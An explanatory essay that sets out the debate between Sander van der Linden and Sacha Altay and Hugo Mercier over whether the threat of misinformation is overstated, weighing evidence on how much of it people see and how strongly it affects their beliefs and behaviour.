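# Is the threat of misinformation overstated? Sander van der Linden against Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier

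## Who disagrees, and about what?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Research on misinformation and public alarm about it both grew quickly after the 2016 American presidential election. In January 2024, after surveying some 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk of the next two years, ahead of war. Some researchers think this alarm is out of proportion. These skeptics accept that misinformation exists and sometimes does harm, but they hold that people meet less of it than most commentators suppose and that it changes fewer minds.

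Sander van der Linden is one of Altay and Mercier's most active opponents. He is a social psychologist at Cambridge, where he directs the Social Decision-Making Laboratory, and his university profile lists persuasion, conspiracy theories and deepfakes among his subjects. Much of his work is about making people resistant to manipulation. In his online game *Bad News*, players fabricate stories to win followers, and he explains the theory behind it in his book *Foolproof* (2023).

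Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, came to misinformation from the general study of reasoning and communication. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues against the idea that people are gullible. Sacha Altay, whom the Oxford Internet Institute listed at the University of Zurich in 2023, studies misinformation and what to do about it. In *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?* he argued that people encounter less misinformation than they think, and that it often reflects existing social and political problems.

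### What counts as misinformation

Someone who tells a friend, in good faith, that an alternative therapy cures cancer is spreading misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive or harm, as when cigarette companies in the 1950s and 1960s publicly disputed a link between smoking and lung cancer that they knew existed. Fake news, as most researchers measure it, means fabricated stories made to look like real news. One such story, published in 2016 on a site styled after a local television station's, claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump.

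Misleading content is harder to identify because it has true elements and creates a false impression through omission, framing or bad reasoning. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, van der Linden gave the example of a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. The doctor did die, and federal health officials were investigating, but the headline suggested that the vaccine had killed him. A fact-checker couldn't rate the headline false, and a study that counts visits to untrustworthy websites would miss it because the Tribune isn't on any list of such sites.

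Mercier doesn't dispute these definitions. When he and van der Linden talked for Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* in December 2024, they used the terms in much the same way, and both relied on the estimate that fake news makes up 1 to 5 percent of news consumption. They disagree about how much can be concluded from that figure. Van der Linden thinks that counting only outlandish falsehoods, such as the story that reptiles govern the world, defines misinformation so narrowly that the problem disappears. Altay has moved partly towards this view. In a review from early 2023, he and two co-authors urged researchers to move on from blatant fabrications, which they think have minimal effects, and study subtler material such as partisan selection of true facts.

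### Mercier's theory: open vigilance

The argument about quantities reflects two different views of how people come to believe things. Mercier starts from the evolution of animal signals. Richard Dawkins and a colleague argued in the 1970s and 1980s that communication lasts only where sender and receiver both gain from it on average. If listening did listeners more harm than good, natural selection would favour those who stopped listening, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight. Humans rely on communication for nearly everything they do, so human listeners must have gained from it. Mercier infers that they gained only because they could tell good messages from bad.

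In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier argued that humans evolved to become more open to what others tell them, rather than more sceptical. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. If our ancestors were similar, they started out distrustful and could accept more from others only as they got better at checking it. Mercier calls the result open vigilance. People weigh the quality of an argument, the speaker's competence and whether the speaker wishes them well, and by his account even three-year-olds do this with some skill. In laboratory studies, people who are confident of a wrong answer to a trick problem change their minds fairly easily once someone shows them a sound argument for the right one.

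When people can't use any of these checks, the sensible default is to ignore the message. Mercier therefore expects mass persuasion to fail, and he reads the research on advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytizing as showing tiny effects. False beliefs are still common, he argues, because people look for claims that suit what they already think or want, and the media supply them. Some of these beliefs also have little effect on how people act. Mercier points out that people who say the CIA organised the attacks of September 11 say so openly and without fear, whereas an employee who has watched the boss shred documents tends to keep quiet.

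Mercier grants that nobody evolved to deal with TikTok, but he thinks the mismatch between old minds and new media mostly leads people to reject true and useful information rather than accept falsehoods. Many ignore even hurricane warnings. When pressed with a comparison to junk food, he replied that most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 percent, which he considered not bad given the temptations. But a small daily surplus, kept up for years, is enough to make a person obese, and van der Linden's worry about misinformation is also largely about accumulation. The evolutionary argument is also about averages. It makes wholesale gullibility unlikely, but Mercier himself says that deception "undoubtedly" happens, and the argument can't show how often people are wrong about vaccines or elections today.

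### Van der Linden's theory: contagion and inoculation

Van der Linden begins with ordinary mental shortcuts. He most readily cites the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to give more credence to a claim they have heard before. In *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful in preventing its spread*, a November 2024 article for the British magazine The Skeptic, he writes that the effect appears in 85 percent of a typical sample, whether or not the claim is plausible and even when people already know it is false. That figure doesn't measure how much repetition changes people's beliefs, which matters more for the dispute with Mercier than how many people show the effect.

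To this psychology he adds a model of spread. Epidemiologists divide a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered or resistant (R). Applied to a rumour, the infected are the people who are currently passing it on. If β is the rate at which spreaders recruit others and γ the rate at which they stop, the simplest version of the model is:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

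dR/dt = γI

A rumour that starts with a few people grows if each spreader recruits, on average, more than one other person before stopping. This average is the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. Van der Linden reports that researchers have found R0 values above 1 for most social media platforms, with higher values on some, such as Gab. He told CJR that the comparison with a virus is "literal", meaning that the same equations describe both.

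The remedy comes from the same comparison. Psychological inoculation, or prebunking, warns people of a falsehood or a manipulative technique before they meet it, shows them a weakened example and refutes it. The game *Bad News* does this by having players use the techniques themselves, including impersonation and the false dichotomy. In the model, inoculation takes people out of the susceptible group before the rumour arrives. With an R0 of 2, a rumour could not grow once half the population was fully resistant (the general threshold is 1 − 1/R0). Real inoculation protects people only partially, so a larger share would need it.

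Skeptics have long objected to comparing misinformation to a virus. Simon and Camargo (2021), in *Autopsy of a metaphor*, traced the use of the word "infodemic" during the Covid-19 pandemic and argued that it lumps together several kinds of social behaviour and oversimplifies how information travels. Altay and his co-authors took up this criticism in their 2023 review. A virus copies itself from body to body, but people interpret what they read, and two readers of the same tweet come away with different ideas. People also share things to mock them, to express outrage or to show which side they are on. These critics argue that calling all of them infected revives an old theory in which the media inject opinions into passive audiences.

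Van der Linden was answering other critics, the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian, Philip Higham and Tina Seabrooke, but his defence is relevant to this objection too. He says many infection models already allow for people who differ in susceptibility and for exposure that builds up over several contacts. Some rumours spread after a single contact, while vaccine hesitancy behaves more like what network scientists call a complex contagion, which takes repeated exposure from trusted sources. Modellers can adjust the thresholds to reflect this difference. He adds that dozens of studies have found such models fit social network data very well.

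The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model fitted to sharing data describes who passes a message on, and it would fit a true story or a joke in the same way. (Van der Linden himself writes of how "(mis)information" spreads.) Such a model can therefore describe diffusion well but leave open whether the people who shared a message believed it or acted on it, so the critics' objection stands on those points. Van der Linden's better argument is that about a third of Americans believe the 2020 election was stolen, a belief so specific that he thinks it must have passed from person to person. Altay and Mercier later conceded something close to this.

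### The exchange, 2023 to 2026

For a long time, each side argued against general opinion rather than against the other. In early 2023 the skeptics published a review listing six misconceptions they had found in the press and the research literature, including that the internet is rife with misinformation and that misinformation strongly influences behaviour. Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) extended the case to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or audio on request, in *Misinformation reloaded?*. Neither paper was a reply to van der Linden.

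Van der Linden's side published similarly broad articles in 2024. In January, Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman (2024) made the general case for concern in *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. In October, van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024) objected to a series of opinion pieces that played the problem down in *Misinformation is a threat to society*. Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including van der Linden, gave the fullest statement in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, where they argued against a "minimizing position" in recent academic debate. It appeared online in *American Psychologist* on 12 December 2024 and in print in 2025.

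Undark, a science magazine based at MIT, released a conversation between van der Linden and Mercier as an episode of its podcast *Entanglements*. The host, Brooke Borel, interviewed each man alone and then brought them together to look for common ground, and they found a little. Van der Linden agreed that trust and values matter to vaccination and that people seek out information that confirms their views, while Mercier accepted that false reports play a role "at the margin". They disagreed about the effects of a notorious paper about vaccines and autism, and about propaganda in the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide. Neither changed his mind, and both said the talk had gone about as they expected, though each thought he now understood the other better.

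They also disagreed about priorities, which studies of exposure or persuasion could not settle alone. Mercier would put little of society's additional effort into fighting misinformation, though he did not want everyone who does that work to stop. Van der Linden answered that misinformation is dangerous in itself and also worsens other dangers, including climate change and war. At the end Borel asked whether they might work together. Mercier thought an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together to test their disagreement, would be interesting in principle. Van der Linden suggested that they first try a topic they agreed on.

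In 2026 they were on opposite sides again, this time by name. *Misinformation is a symptom* (Altay and Mercier, 2026) is a commentary on the article by Ecker and colleagues, and *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) is a reply to that commentary in the same journal. The two camps engage with each other most plainly in this exchange and in the podcast.

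### Three questions

Much of the confusion in the wider debate comes from mixing up three questions that need different evidence. One is how much misinformation people see. The answer depends heavily on the definition, as *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) shows with two well-known works. Researchers who counted false claims from unreliable clickbait sites found that the average user sees very little. Others who included hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets found a large and systemic problem. Both findings can be correct, and the remaining dispute is about how common misleading content is and what total it should be measured against.

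The second disagreement is about how misinformation affects the people who encounter it. Altay and Mercier accept that it shapes the form false beliefs take. For example, people who distrust vaccines say that vaccines cause autism because that claim is in circulation. But they deny that the claim therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. They argue that mistrust and polarization make people both want to believe the claim and refuse to vaccinate, so most of them would still refuse if the claim disappeared. Tay and colleagues think causes run in both directions, because misinformation can worsen the social problems that make people more likely to believe it. They think a fair estimate of its effects has to include these indirect ones.

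In the podcast, the same disagreement was about where prior attitudes come from. Van der Linden said that nobody wakes up believing that Jews control the media; someone has to spread the idea. Mercier said that people in conflict over territory or resources invent reasons to despise each other without much help. A correlation between believing a falsehood and acting badly is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers need cases in which exposure to a falsehood changed for reasons unrelated to what the audience already thought.

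The last disagreement is over whether AI changes either answer. Simon and colleagues expected it to change little, because demand and attention already limit how much misinformation people take in. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the 2024 elections confirmed this expectation. Van der Linden sees AI as a tool that produces convincing falsehoods cheaply but can also produce prebunks. Mercier's theory makes this question harder for the skeptics than the other two. He thinks mass persuasion is weak partly because audiences cannot argue back, but chatbots can reach a mass audience and still let people argue back.

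## How much misinformation do people encounter?

In their 2023 review, Altay and two co-authors challenged three popular beliefs about misinformation: that it is a social media problem, that the internet is full of it, and that falsehood spreads faster than truth. They think large counts have misled people, because almost any count on the internet is large and means little until compared with everything else people were reading and sharing at the time.

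### The case that exposure is low

Between 1 August and 8 November 2016, the twenty most popular fake news stories about the American election drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook. Facebook then had about 1.5 billion users. If each had shared, liked or commented on just one item a week, they would have produced about 21 billion actions in that time, and the fake stories would account for about 0.042 percent of them. Most users probably did more than that, which would make the percentage smaller. But the calculation compares stories about an American election with the activity of users worldwide, and it leaves out every fake story below the top twenty.

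Web traffic early in the pandemic followed the same pattern. In March 2020, untrustworthy websites had 30 million more views than a year earlier, while trustworthy ones gained two billion.

Altay and his co-authors argue that researchers find misinformation on social media partly because that is where they look. Twitter data used to be easy to collect, and in May 2022 Google Scholar listed 578 papers with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title, but only seven with "fake news" and "television". Yet television brings politicians' claims to very large audiences. American cable channels showed Donald Trump's tweets for a total of 32 hours in the last year of his first term. This is a reason not to blame social media alone, but it also means that nobody has measured a large part of the problem. Altay acknowledged in PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation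 research* that researchers still know very little about misinformation on television or in memes.

According to the review, misinformation makes up 0.15 percent of the American media diet and 0.16 percent of the time French people spend online. These percentages are similar but have different bases. The American figure includes television, and news makes up about 14 percent of that diet, so misinformation is roughly 1 percent of the news Americans consume. In France, news takes up only 3 percent of time online, and unreliable sources account for about 5 percent of that.

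The French data come from Cordonier and Brest (2021), *Comment les Français s'informent-ils sur Internet ?*, a study for the Fondation Descartes, a research institute in Paris. The study tracked the phones, computers and tablets of 2,372 adults for thirty days and timed their visits to 2,946 news sources, which the company Storyzy had classified as reliable or unreliable. People spent an average of 4.9 minutes a day on news, including about fifteen seconds on unreliable sources. Sixty-one percent of participants visited no unreliable sources.

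That last figure is easy to misread because 17 percent of participants visited no news source at all. Of those who did, nearly half (39 out of 83) visited an unreliable source at least once during the month, and these visitors spent on average 11 percent of their news time on such sources. Cordonier and Brest called the exposure significant but contained overall. Their method did not capture what people read or watched in their social media feeds without opening a source's own page.

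People consume this material very unevenly, which averages don't show. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) found this pattern repeatedly when they reviewed the American evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Around the 2016 election, untrustworthy sites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites, but the fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62 percent of those visits. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. On average, those users saw eighty times as many such links as the typical figure for all users, while everyone else saw about a fifth of that figure. Less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

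Americans guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, so the skeptics are right that the public greatly overestimates the kind of exposure these studies measure. But Budak and colleagues still want to hold platforms accountable for what the heaviest consumers see, because they think the risk of real harm is greatest among them. They also warn that conditions may be worse in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, where data are scarce. Van der Linden could accept all of this, because he thinks misleading a small, vulnerable group can be enough to do damage.

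### Does falsehood spread faster than truth?

This belief owes much to a study of Twitter that Vosoughi and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2018. They found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But they looked only at stories that fact-checkers had examined. Fact-checkers have little reason to examine news that nobody contests, so the sample left out most of the true stories that go viral, such as coverage of the wedding of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, which drew at least 6.9 million interactions on Facebook. Vosoughi and his colleagues were therefore comparing disputed stories that proved false with disputed stories that proved true.

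Altay and his co-authors accept the finding on those terms and note that its authors explained the limitation publicly. They object to the headlines that followed. Later work also gave mixed results. Researchers comparing several platforms found that news from reliable and questionable sources spread in much the same way, and during the pandemic Twitter users retweeted fact-checks and scientific evidence more than false claims.

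Van der Linden's side still uses the 2018 result, but states it more carefully than the headlines did. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) write that misinformation travelled deeper, faster and farther than "fact-checked true information", and that patterns of spread vary from platform to platform. The two sides have little left to dispute when the result is stated this way. Speed is also a poor guide to prevalence, since a rumour can spread quickly through its audience and still be a tiny part of what that audience reads.

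### Van der Linden's reply

Van der Linden objects mainly that the low figures leave too much out. He told Undark that researchers use narrow definitions, that platforms keep much of their data private, and that nobody adds up the misinformation one person encounters on Instagram, WhatsApp and TikTok, on cable news and in conversation with neighbours. He suspects that current estimates hugely understate total exposure.

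Borel, the host, asked why the missing data would show a bigger problem. Van der Linden replied that if people were seeing wonderful, factual information, the companies would have no reason to hide it. This is a weak argument, because companies also guard their data for privacy and competitive reasons, whatever the data show. In one case, incomplete data made the problem look bigger. Facebook gave researchers a set of links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, and 7.0 percent of clicks on those links went to fake news sites. Budak and colleagues report that the figure was 2.5 percent in representative data.

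Adding up exposure across platforms would raise the number of falsehoods each person is known to encounter. It wouldn't necessarily raise their share of what that person sees, because every new source also brings true material. When researchers add television to Americans' online reading, fake news websites fall to about 0.1 percent of the total. But this figure counts television only in the denominator, so any falsehood a viewer hears on a news channel is counted as ordinary media use. This is the kind of omission van der Linden has in mind.

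Van der Linden's own estimates are much higher. For health, he said, perhaps 20 or 30 percent of what people see in their feeds is misleading. He said that for politics, manipulated images can make up as much as 25 percent of all images people see on a platform like Facebook.

The image figure almost certainly comes from *Visual Misinformation on Facebook* by Yang, Davis and Hindman (2023). They collected more than 13 million posts from American public pages and groups in the three months before the 2020 election, drew a random sample of 1,000 political images and found misinformation in 23 percent. In a second sample, of images that showed political figures, the rate was 20 percent. The figure is therefore a share of publicly posted political images, though van der Linden described it as a share of all images on Facebook. It also gives a post seen by ten people the same weight as one seen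 by a million, so people's actual exposure could be higher or lower.

Even so, the study exposes a gap in the skeptics' evidence. Hindman argued in *Visual misinformation is widespread on Facebook* that earlier work had "missed most of the story" because it tracked links to fake news sites, whereas images are the biggest source of misinformation on the platform. Studies that track links miss misleading pictures that users upload, because those pictures have no web address to check.

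The health figure is harder to assess because van der Linden didn't name the study behind it, and Borel introduced it only as one on misleading health information. If the sample included only posts about health, then 20 to 30 percent is a share of health posts, not of whole feeds. If health posts made up 5 percent of a person's feed, misleading ones would make up 1 to 1.5 percent of it. Until someone identifies the study, the figure is weak evidence.

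### One feed, several rates

Suppose someone scrolls past 1,000 posts in a week. Of these, 900 are about topics such as friends, sport and cooking, and 100 are about news and politics. Of those 100, 60 are links to articles and 40 are images. Two of the links lead to sites on a list of untrustworthy sources. Another six lead to respectable outlets but have misleading headlines, and ten of the images are misleading.

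| What counts as misinformation | Posts | Share of the 100 news posts | Share of all 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to listed sites | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Those, plus misleading headlines | 8 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Those, plus misleading images | 18 | 18% | 1.8% |

A researcher who looked only at political images would report 25 percent (10 out of 40). A skeptic could report 0.2 percent for the same week, and both would be correct. Someone who preferred counts to percentages could say that this person sees more than 900 misleading posts a year.

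The best denominator depends on the question. Misinformation's share of all media use shows how much attention it gets, and supports the skeptics' view that people are more often uninformed than misinformed. This measure is less useful for judging whether someone is well informed about vaccines, because unrelated content, such as holiday photographs, doesn't correct false claims about vaccines. For that purpose, it is better to compare misinformation with other material on the same subject, which usually gives higher rates.

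### Do the low figures fit the definition?

Altay and his co-authors define misinformation as broadly as van der Linden does, and they too want researchers to study its subtler forms. But the figures in their review measure something narrower, and most of them are based on lists of untrustworthy sources. This method counts true stories on those sites as misinformation and treats everything in a respectable newspaper as reliable, including the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor and the vaccine. According to the Pulitzer Center, content that misleads without being outright false appears to have the widest reach, and Facebook users saw far more such content about Covid-19 vaccines than stories flagged by fact-checkers.

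The low figures are therefore good evidence that people seldom visit disreputable websites, but poor evidence about how common misinformation is as the skeptics themselves define it. Ecker and colleagues rely on this difference when they argue that misinformation is a "nonnegligible" part of what people see once researchers apply "reasonably inclusive" definitions. Their claim is probably true, but it is modest and depends heavily on which definitions count as reasonable.

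A broad definition also has drawbacks. Researchers can check a web address against a list, but deciding whether a headline misleads takes judgement, and people with different politics will judge differently. The choice of definition can even reverse a result. In 2016 BuzzFeed reported that fake news had outperformed real news on Facebook before the election. When a later researcher, Rogers, removed hyperpartisan outlets such as Fox News from the fake category, reliable news far outperformed fake news. No one has yet measured a whole population's exposure to broadly defined misinformation, online and offline, so how much of it people encounter remains unknown.

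### If misinformation is rare, is it worth fighting?

The skeptics draw a practical conclusion from low prevalence. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, built a model to compare two strategies, which are making people less likely to believe misinformation and making them more likely to believe reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people who come across news items and accept or reject each one. The model scores the result by adding up the reliable items people accept, subtracting the misinformation they accept, and dividing by the total number of items. If m is the share of misinformation, r the proportion of reliable items that people accept and f the proportion of misinformation they accept, the average score is:

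Score = 100 × [(1 − m)r − mf]

The starting values are m = 0.05, r = 0.6 and f = 0.3. The first comes from studies of news consumption and the other two from experiments in which participants judged true and fake stories. They give a score of 55.5. If people stopped believing misinformation altogether, the score would rise only to 57, because there was so little of it to believe. The same gain would follow if people accepted slightly more of the reliable news. The required rise in r is:

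mf / (1 − m)

With the starting values, this comes to about 1.6 percentage points. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier report about one point. The difference probably comes from how the simulation assigns each person's acceptance rate. It draws the rates from a bell curve cut off at zero, so people still accept about 8 percent of misinformation even when the average is set to zero.

Either way, the result depends on m, the disputed prevalence of misinformation. At a prevalence of 1 percent, raising the acceptance of reliable news by 0.3 points would have the same effect as eliminating misinformation. At 10 percent it would take 3.3 points, and at 18 percent, the broadest rate for news posts in the example above, 6.6 points. People probably also believe misleading newspaper headlines more readily than fabricated stories. If they accepted such material as often as reliable news, the last figure would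 double to about 13 points. The authors tested a case in which people believe 90 percent of misinformation, but kept its prevalence at 5 percent. They also say that their prevalence estimates leave out personal posts, group chats and memes.

The score treats all items as equally important, so believing in a fake cancer cure lowers it by no more than believing a correct football result raises it. The authors answer that a true item could rebut any false one, and that accepting the rebuttal would do as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. That holds for people who have seen the falsehood or are about to, but the rebuttal is worth much less to everyone else, and most of the reliable news in the model doesn't rebut any falsehood.

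Acerbi, Altay and Mercier think existing efforts help to keep misinformation rare, so their claim is only about where additional effort should go. One reply is that countering misinformation doesn't rule out promoting accurate information. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend that health authorities do both, by debunking and prebunking false claims and by having trusted local figures pass on accurate information.

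The two aims can conflict in the model. Suppose a campaign halves belief in misinformation, from 30 to 15 percent, but also makes people more suspicious of news in general. At a prevalence of 5 percent, a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the acceptance of reliable news would cancel the gain. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that some prebunking slightly lowers trust in ambiguous but real news. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that inoculation improves people's overall ability to tell true from false, which serves both aims. It is still unclear where additional money should go, because the model compares hypothetical improvements without including their costs and, as van der Linden and colleagues note, researchers have yet to compare existing interventions.

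## Does misinformation change what people believe and do?

A false story changes what someone does only if they believe it, did not already think the same thing, and act differently because of it. Altay and his co-authors argue that most misinformation does not meet all three conditions. Researchers and journalists often overlook these conditions by treating shares and likes as signs of belief.

### Do surveys exaggerate false beliefs?

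Researchers can ask people directly what they believe, but the wording of survey questions can make false beliefs look more common than they are. In 2018 Luskin and his colleagues examined 180 media surveys about false beliefs. More than 90 percent offered no "don't know" option and used phrases that invite guessing, such as "as far as you know". When the researchers tested the usual wording, 25 percent of answers were wrong. The figure fell to 16 percent when the questions offered a "don't know" option and didn't encourage guessing, and to 5 percent when the researchers counted only confident wrong answers.

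Even confident answers can be unstable. The researcher Graham compared people's answers over time and found that those who were completely certain that climate change was not happening gave answers no more stable than those of people who were just as certain that the sun goes round the Earth. Other respondents use surveys to show partisan loyalty. Many Americans said that Donald Trump's inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's even when they had visual evidence to the contrary, and guessing and partisanship largely explained their answers.

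People are also unreliable about what they have seen. Allcott and Gentzkow showed Americans the 14 most popular fake stories of the 2016 campaign and 14 that the researchers had made up. Fifteen percent said they had seen one of the stories that had circulated, and 14 percent said they had seen one of the invented ones. Nearly all the reported exposure could therefore be guesswork or false memory, though some people who did see the circulated stories had probably forgotten them.

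Early in the pandemic, 4 percent of Americans in one survey reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach, and 4 percent reported doing the same with a household disinfectant. Litman and his colleagues repeated the survey and added absurd questions. The people who claimed to have swallowed cleaning products were the sort of respondents who also claimed to have recently had a fatal heart attack, or to eat concrete for its iron. After removing careless and mischievous respondents, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had swallowed cleaners to prevent infection.

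These studies are good reason to distrust alarming survey results. They are less reassuring about vaccines, because a parent can put off an injection without confidently believing anything false. A parent who has heard that a vaccine might cause autism, and is now unsure, would answer "don't know" and not be counted as misinformed, but the doubt could still keep the child unvaccinated.

### Do people only believe what suits them?

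People mostly consume misinformation that agrees with their politics, so the skeptics expect it to reinforce opinions rather than change them. Their best example is a study by Kim and Kim, who surveyed people before and after the spread of a rumour that Obama was a Muslim. More people believed it afterwards, but almost all of the increase came from those already inclined to dislike him, and the rumour had no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him. Attitudes also only weakly predict behaviour. For example, many people report growing concern about the environment without changing how they live.

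The rumour did, however, lead people to believe something false that they had not believed before. Those people were already unlikely to vote for Obama, so asking them about voting for him could hardly have shown an effect.

Van der Linden's main reply is that earlier misinformation helps create such inclinations. He told Undark that people "aren't blank slates", but that they form their prior views from "an incorrect sampling of the environment". Someone who has spent years hearing false stories about a group will be ready to believe the next one. He therefore wants to count misinformation's total effect, which includes both its direct influence on a particular belief and its indirect influence on attitudes and intuitions. Researchers who compare only people with the same prior attitudes leave out whatever effect earlier misinformation had on those attitudes.

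This statistical objection is sound and weakens Mercier's claim that only prior views matter once exposure is held equal, but it doesn't show how large the missing effect is. Van der Linden said after the conversation that he was intrigued by the problem of separating the views people had all along from those shaped by false information, and he expected it to be a big project.

### Small effects and close elections

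Van der Linden applies his point about small, vulnerable groups to elections. He says misinformation aimed at such a group could change the result of an election decided by a few percentage points.

Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes. Misinformation could reverse the result by making just over 5,000 of the winner's supporters switch sides. If it reached 50,000 voters, it would have to convert about one in ten, or a larger share of the winner's supporters among them if some already backed the other side. If it reached 500,000, it would have to convert about one in a hundred. Whether misinformation could swing a close election therefore depends on its reach and persuasive power as well as the margin, and the skeptics can point out that even professional campaigns have weak effects on voters.

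Almost any small influence could decide an election that close, including an advertisement or bad weather. The argument shows that a small effect would matter, but it isn't evidence that one occurred. Researchers would also have trouble detecting such a small effect. A switch by 5,000 voters in a million is half a percentage point, well within the sampling error of an ordinary opinion poll, so a study that finds no effect can't rule out one large enough to change the winner.

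### Intentions and behaviour

Ecker and colleagues argue that misinformation "has causal impacts on important beliefs and behaviors". The evidence is much better for beliefs and intentions than for behaviour. In their consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues cite a systematic review in which health misinformation harmed beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49 percent of studies, but few of the studies measured behaviour.

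Experiments on intentions don't all agree. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports one experiment in which repeated exposure to invented headlines about Covid-19 vaccines changed how accurate people thought the headlines were, but not whether they intended to be vaccinated. The researchers suggested that isolated exposures may have little practical effect and that sustained exposure may be the danger. *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a 2025 paper, cites work by van der Linden that measured an action rather than an intention, though one that takes little effort. In that work, misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition to stop global warming.

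Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared foreign disinformation on social media with vaccination rates in 166 countries from 2000 to 2018. A one-point rise on a five-point disinformation scale was associated with a drop of two percentage points in average vaccination from one year to the next. But countries that become targets of foreign disinformation may also be going through political conflict or losing trust in government, either of which could lower vaccination. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses that found small effects of conspiracy beliefs on behaviour. One of them also found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted which conspiracy theories they later believed.

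Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, reviewed research from several disciplines and called the evidence for a direct link between misinformation and behaviour weak. *Misinformed about misinformation* says part of the difficulty is that independent researchers lack the platform data needed to connect what people see to what they later do.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

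Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts tried to get round this problem in a May 2024 study in *Science*. They reasoned that content does widespread harm only if many people see it and it influences those who do. They measured exposure and influence separately, then multiplied them.

To measure influence they ran two experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to take a Covid-19 vaccine. A single false item lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not vary significantly with people's party or with their earlier intentions, which counts against the idea that misinformation moves only those who already agree with it. (In ordinary life, of course,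 people choose much of what they read.)

The other experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. A headline's effect depended on how strongly it suggested the vaccine was harmful to health. After the researchers controlled for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

They then used ratings from ordinary people and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine, and combined the predictions with Facebook's records of how often users saw each link between January and March 2021. In simplified form, the calculation is:

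Average effect per user = sum of (views of each link × effect of one view) / number of users

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of all links about the COVID vaccine. That is about 0.037 views for each of the 233 million American Facebook users. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, the average fall per user would be roughly 0.06 points, close to the 0.05 that the researchers reported. Unflagged stories that implied the vaccine was harmful were less persuasive per view, but users saw them hundreds of millions of times. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, gives an estimate that these stories lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links did. A Chicago Tribune headline about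 a doctor who died after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024) read this as support for defining misinformation broadly. They wrote that experts already counted misleading content as misinformation, but nobody had quantified how much that mattered. A skeptic could equally point to the 0.05 points for flagged falsehoods. Researchers from the study wrote in *Scientific American* that narrowly defined fake news is only a very small part of what causes false beliefs, which is close to Altay's position. But flagged links may have had low reach partly because Facebook pushed them down in users' feeds, so the figure doesn't show how much harm they would do without moderation.

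The larger figure also does not measure misinformation exactly. The researchers called the unflagged stories "vaccine-skeptical" because they implied that the vaccine was harmful, which an accurate report of a rare side effect could also do. Van der Linden's reading is strongest for headlines like the Tribune's, which suggested a conclusion that the evidence did not support. The dispute depends in large part on how much of the 2.28 points came from such headlines and how much came from fair reporting of bad news.

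The extrapolation has other limits. Participants stated their intentions right after reading a headline the researchers showed them, whereas a Facebook user may barely notice one or forget it by the next day. Multiplying by views also implies that a person's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. But the data covered only links, not photographs, videos or plain text, so the researchers regard the total as a lower bound.

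MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports the researchers' exploratory estimate that as many as three million more Americans could have been vaccinated if users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. Since 2.28 percent of 233 million is about 5.3 million, this implies that a little over half of the lost intentions would have become vaccinations. The study did not track vaccinations, so the three million is a projection from what people said they would do.

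### The Wakefield dispute

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The claim was false and the journal later retracted the paper. Mercier told van der Linden that MMR refusals rose slightly over the next couple of years, when the media were ignoring the paper but some doctors believed it. He said vaccination did not fall at all once massive media coverage began. Van der Linden said there had been a massive drop, and Mercier offered to show him the graph.

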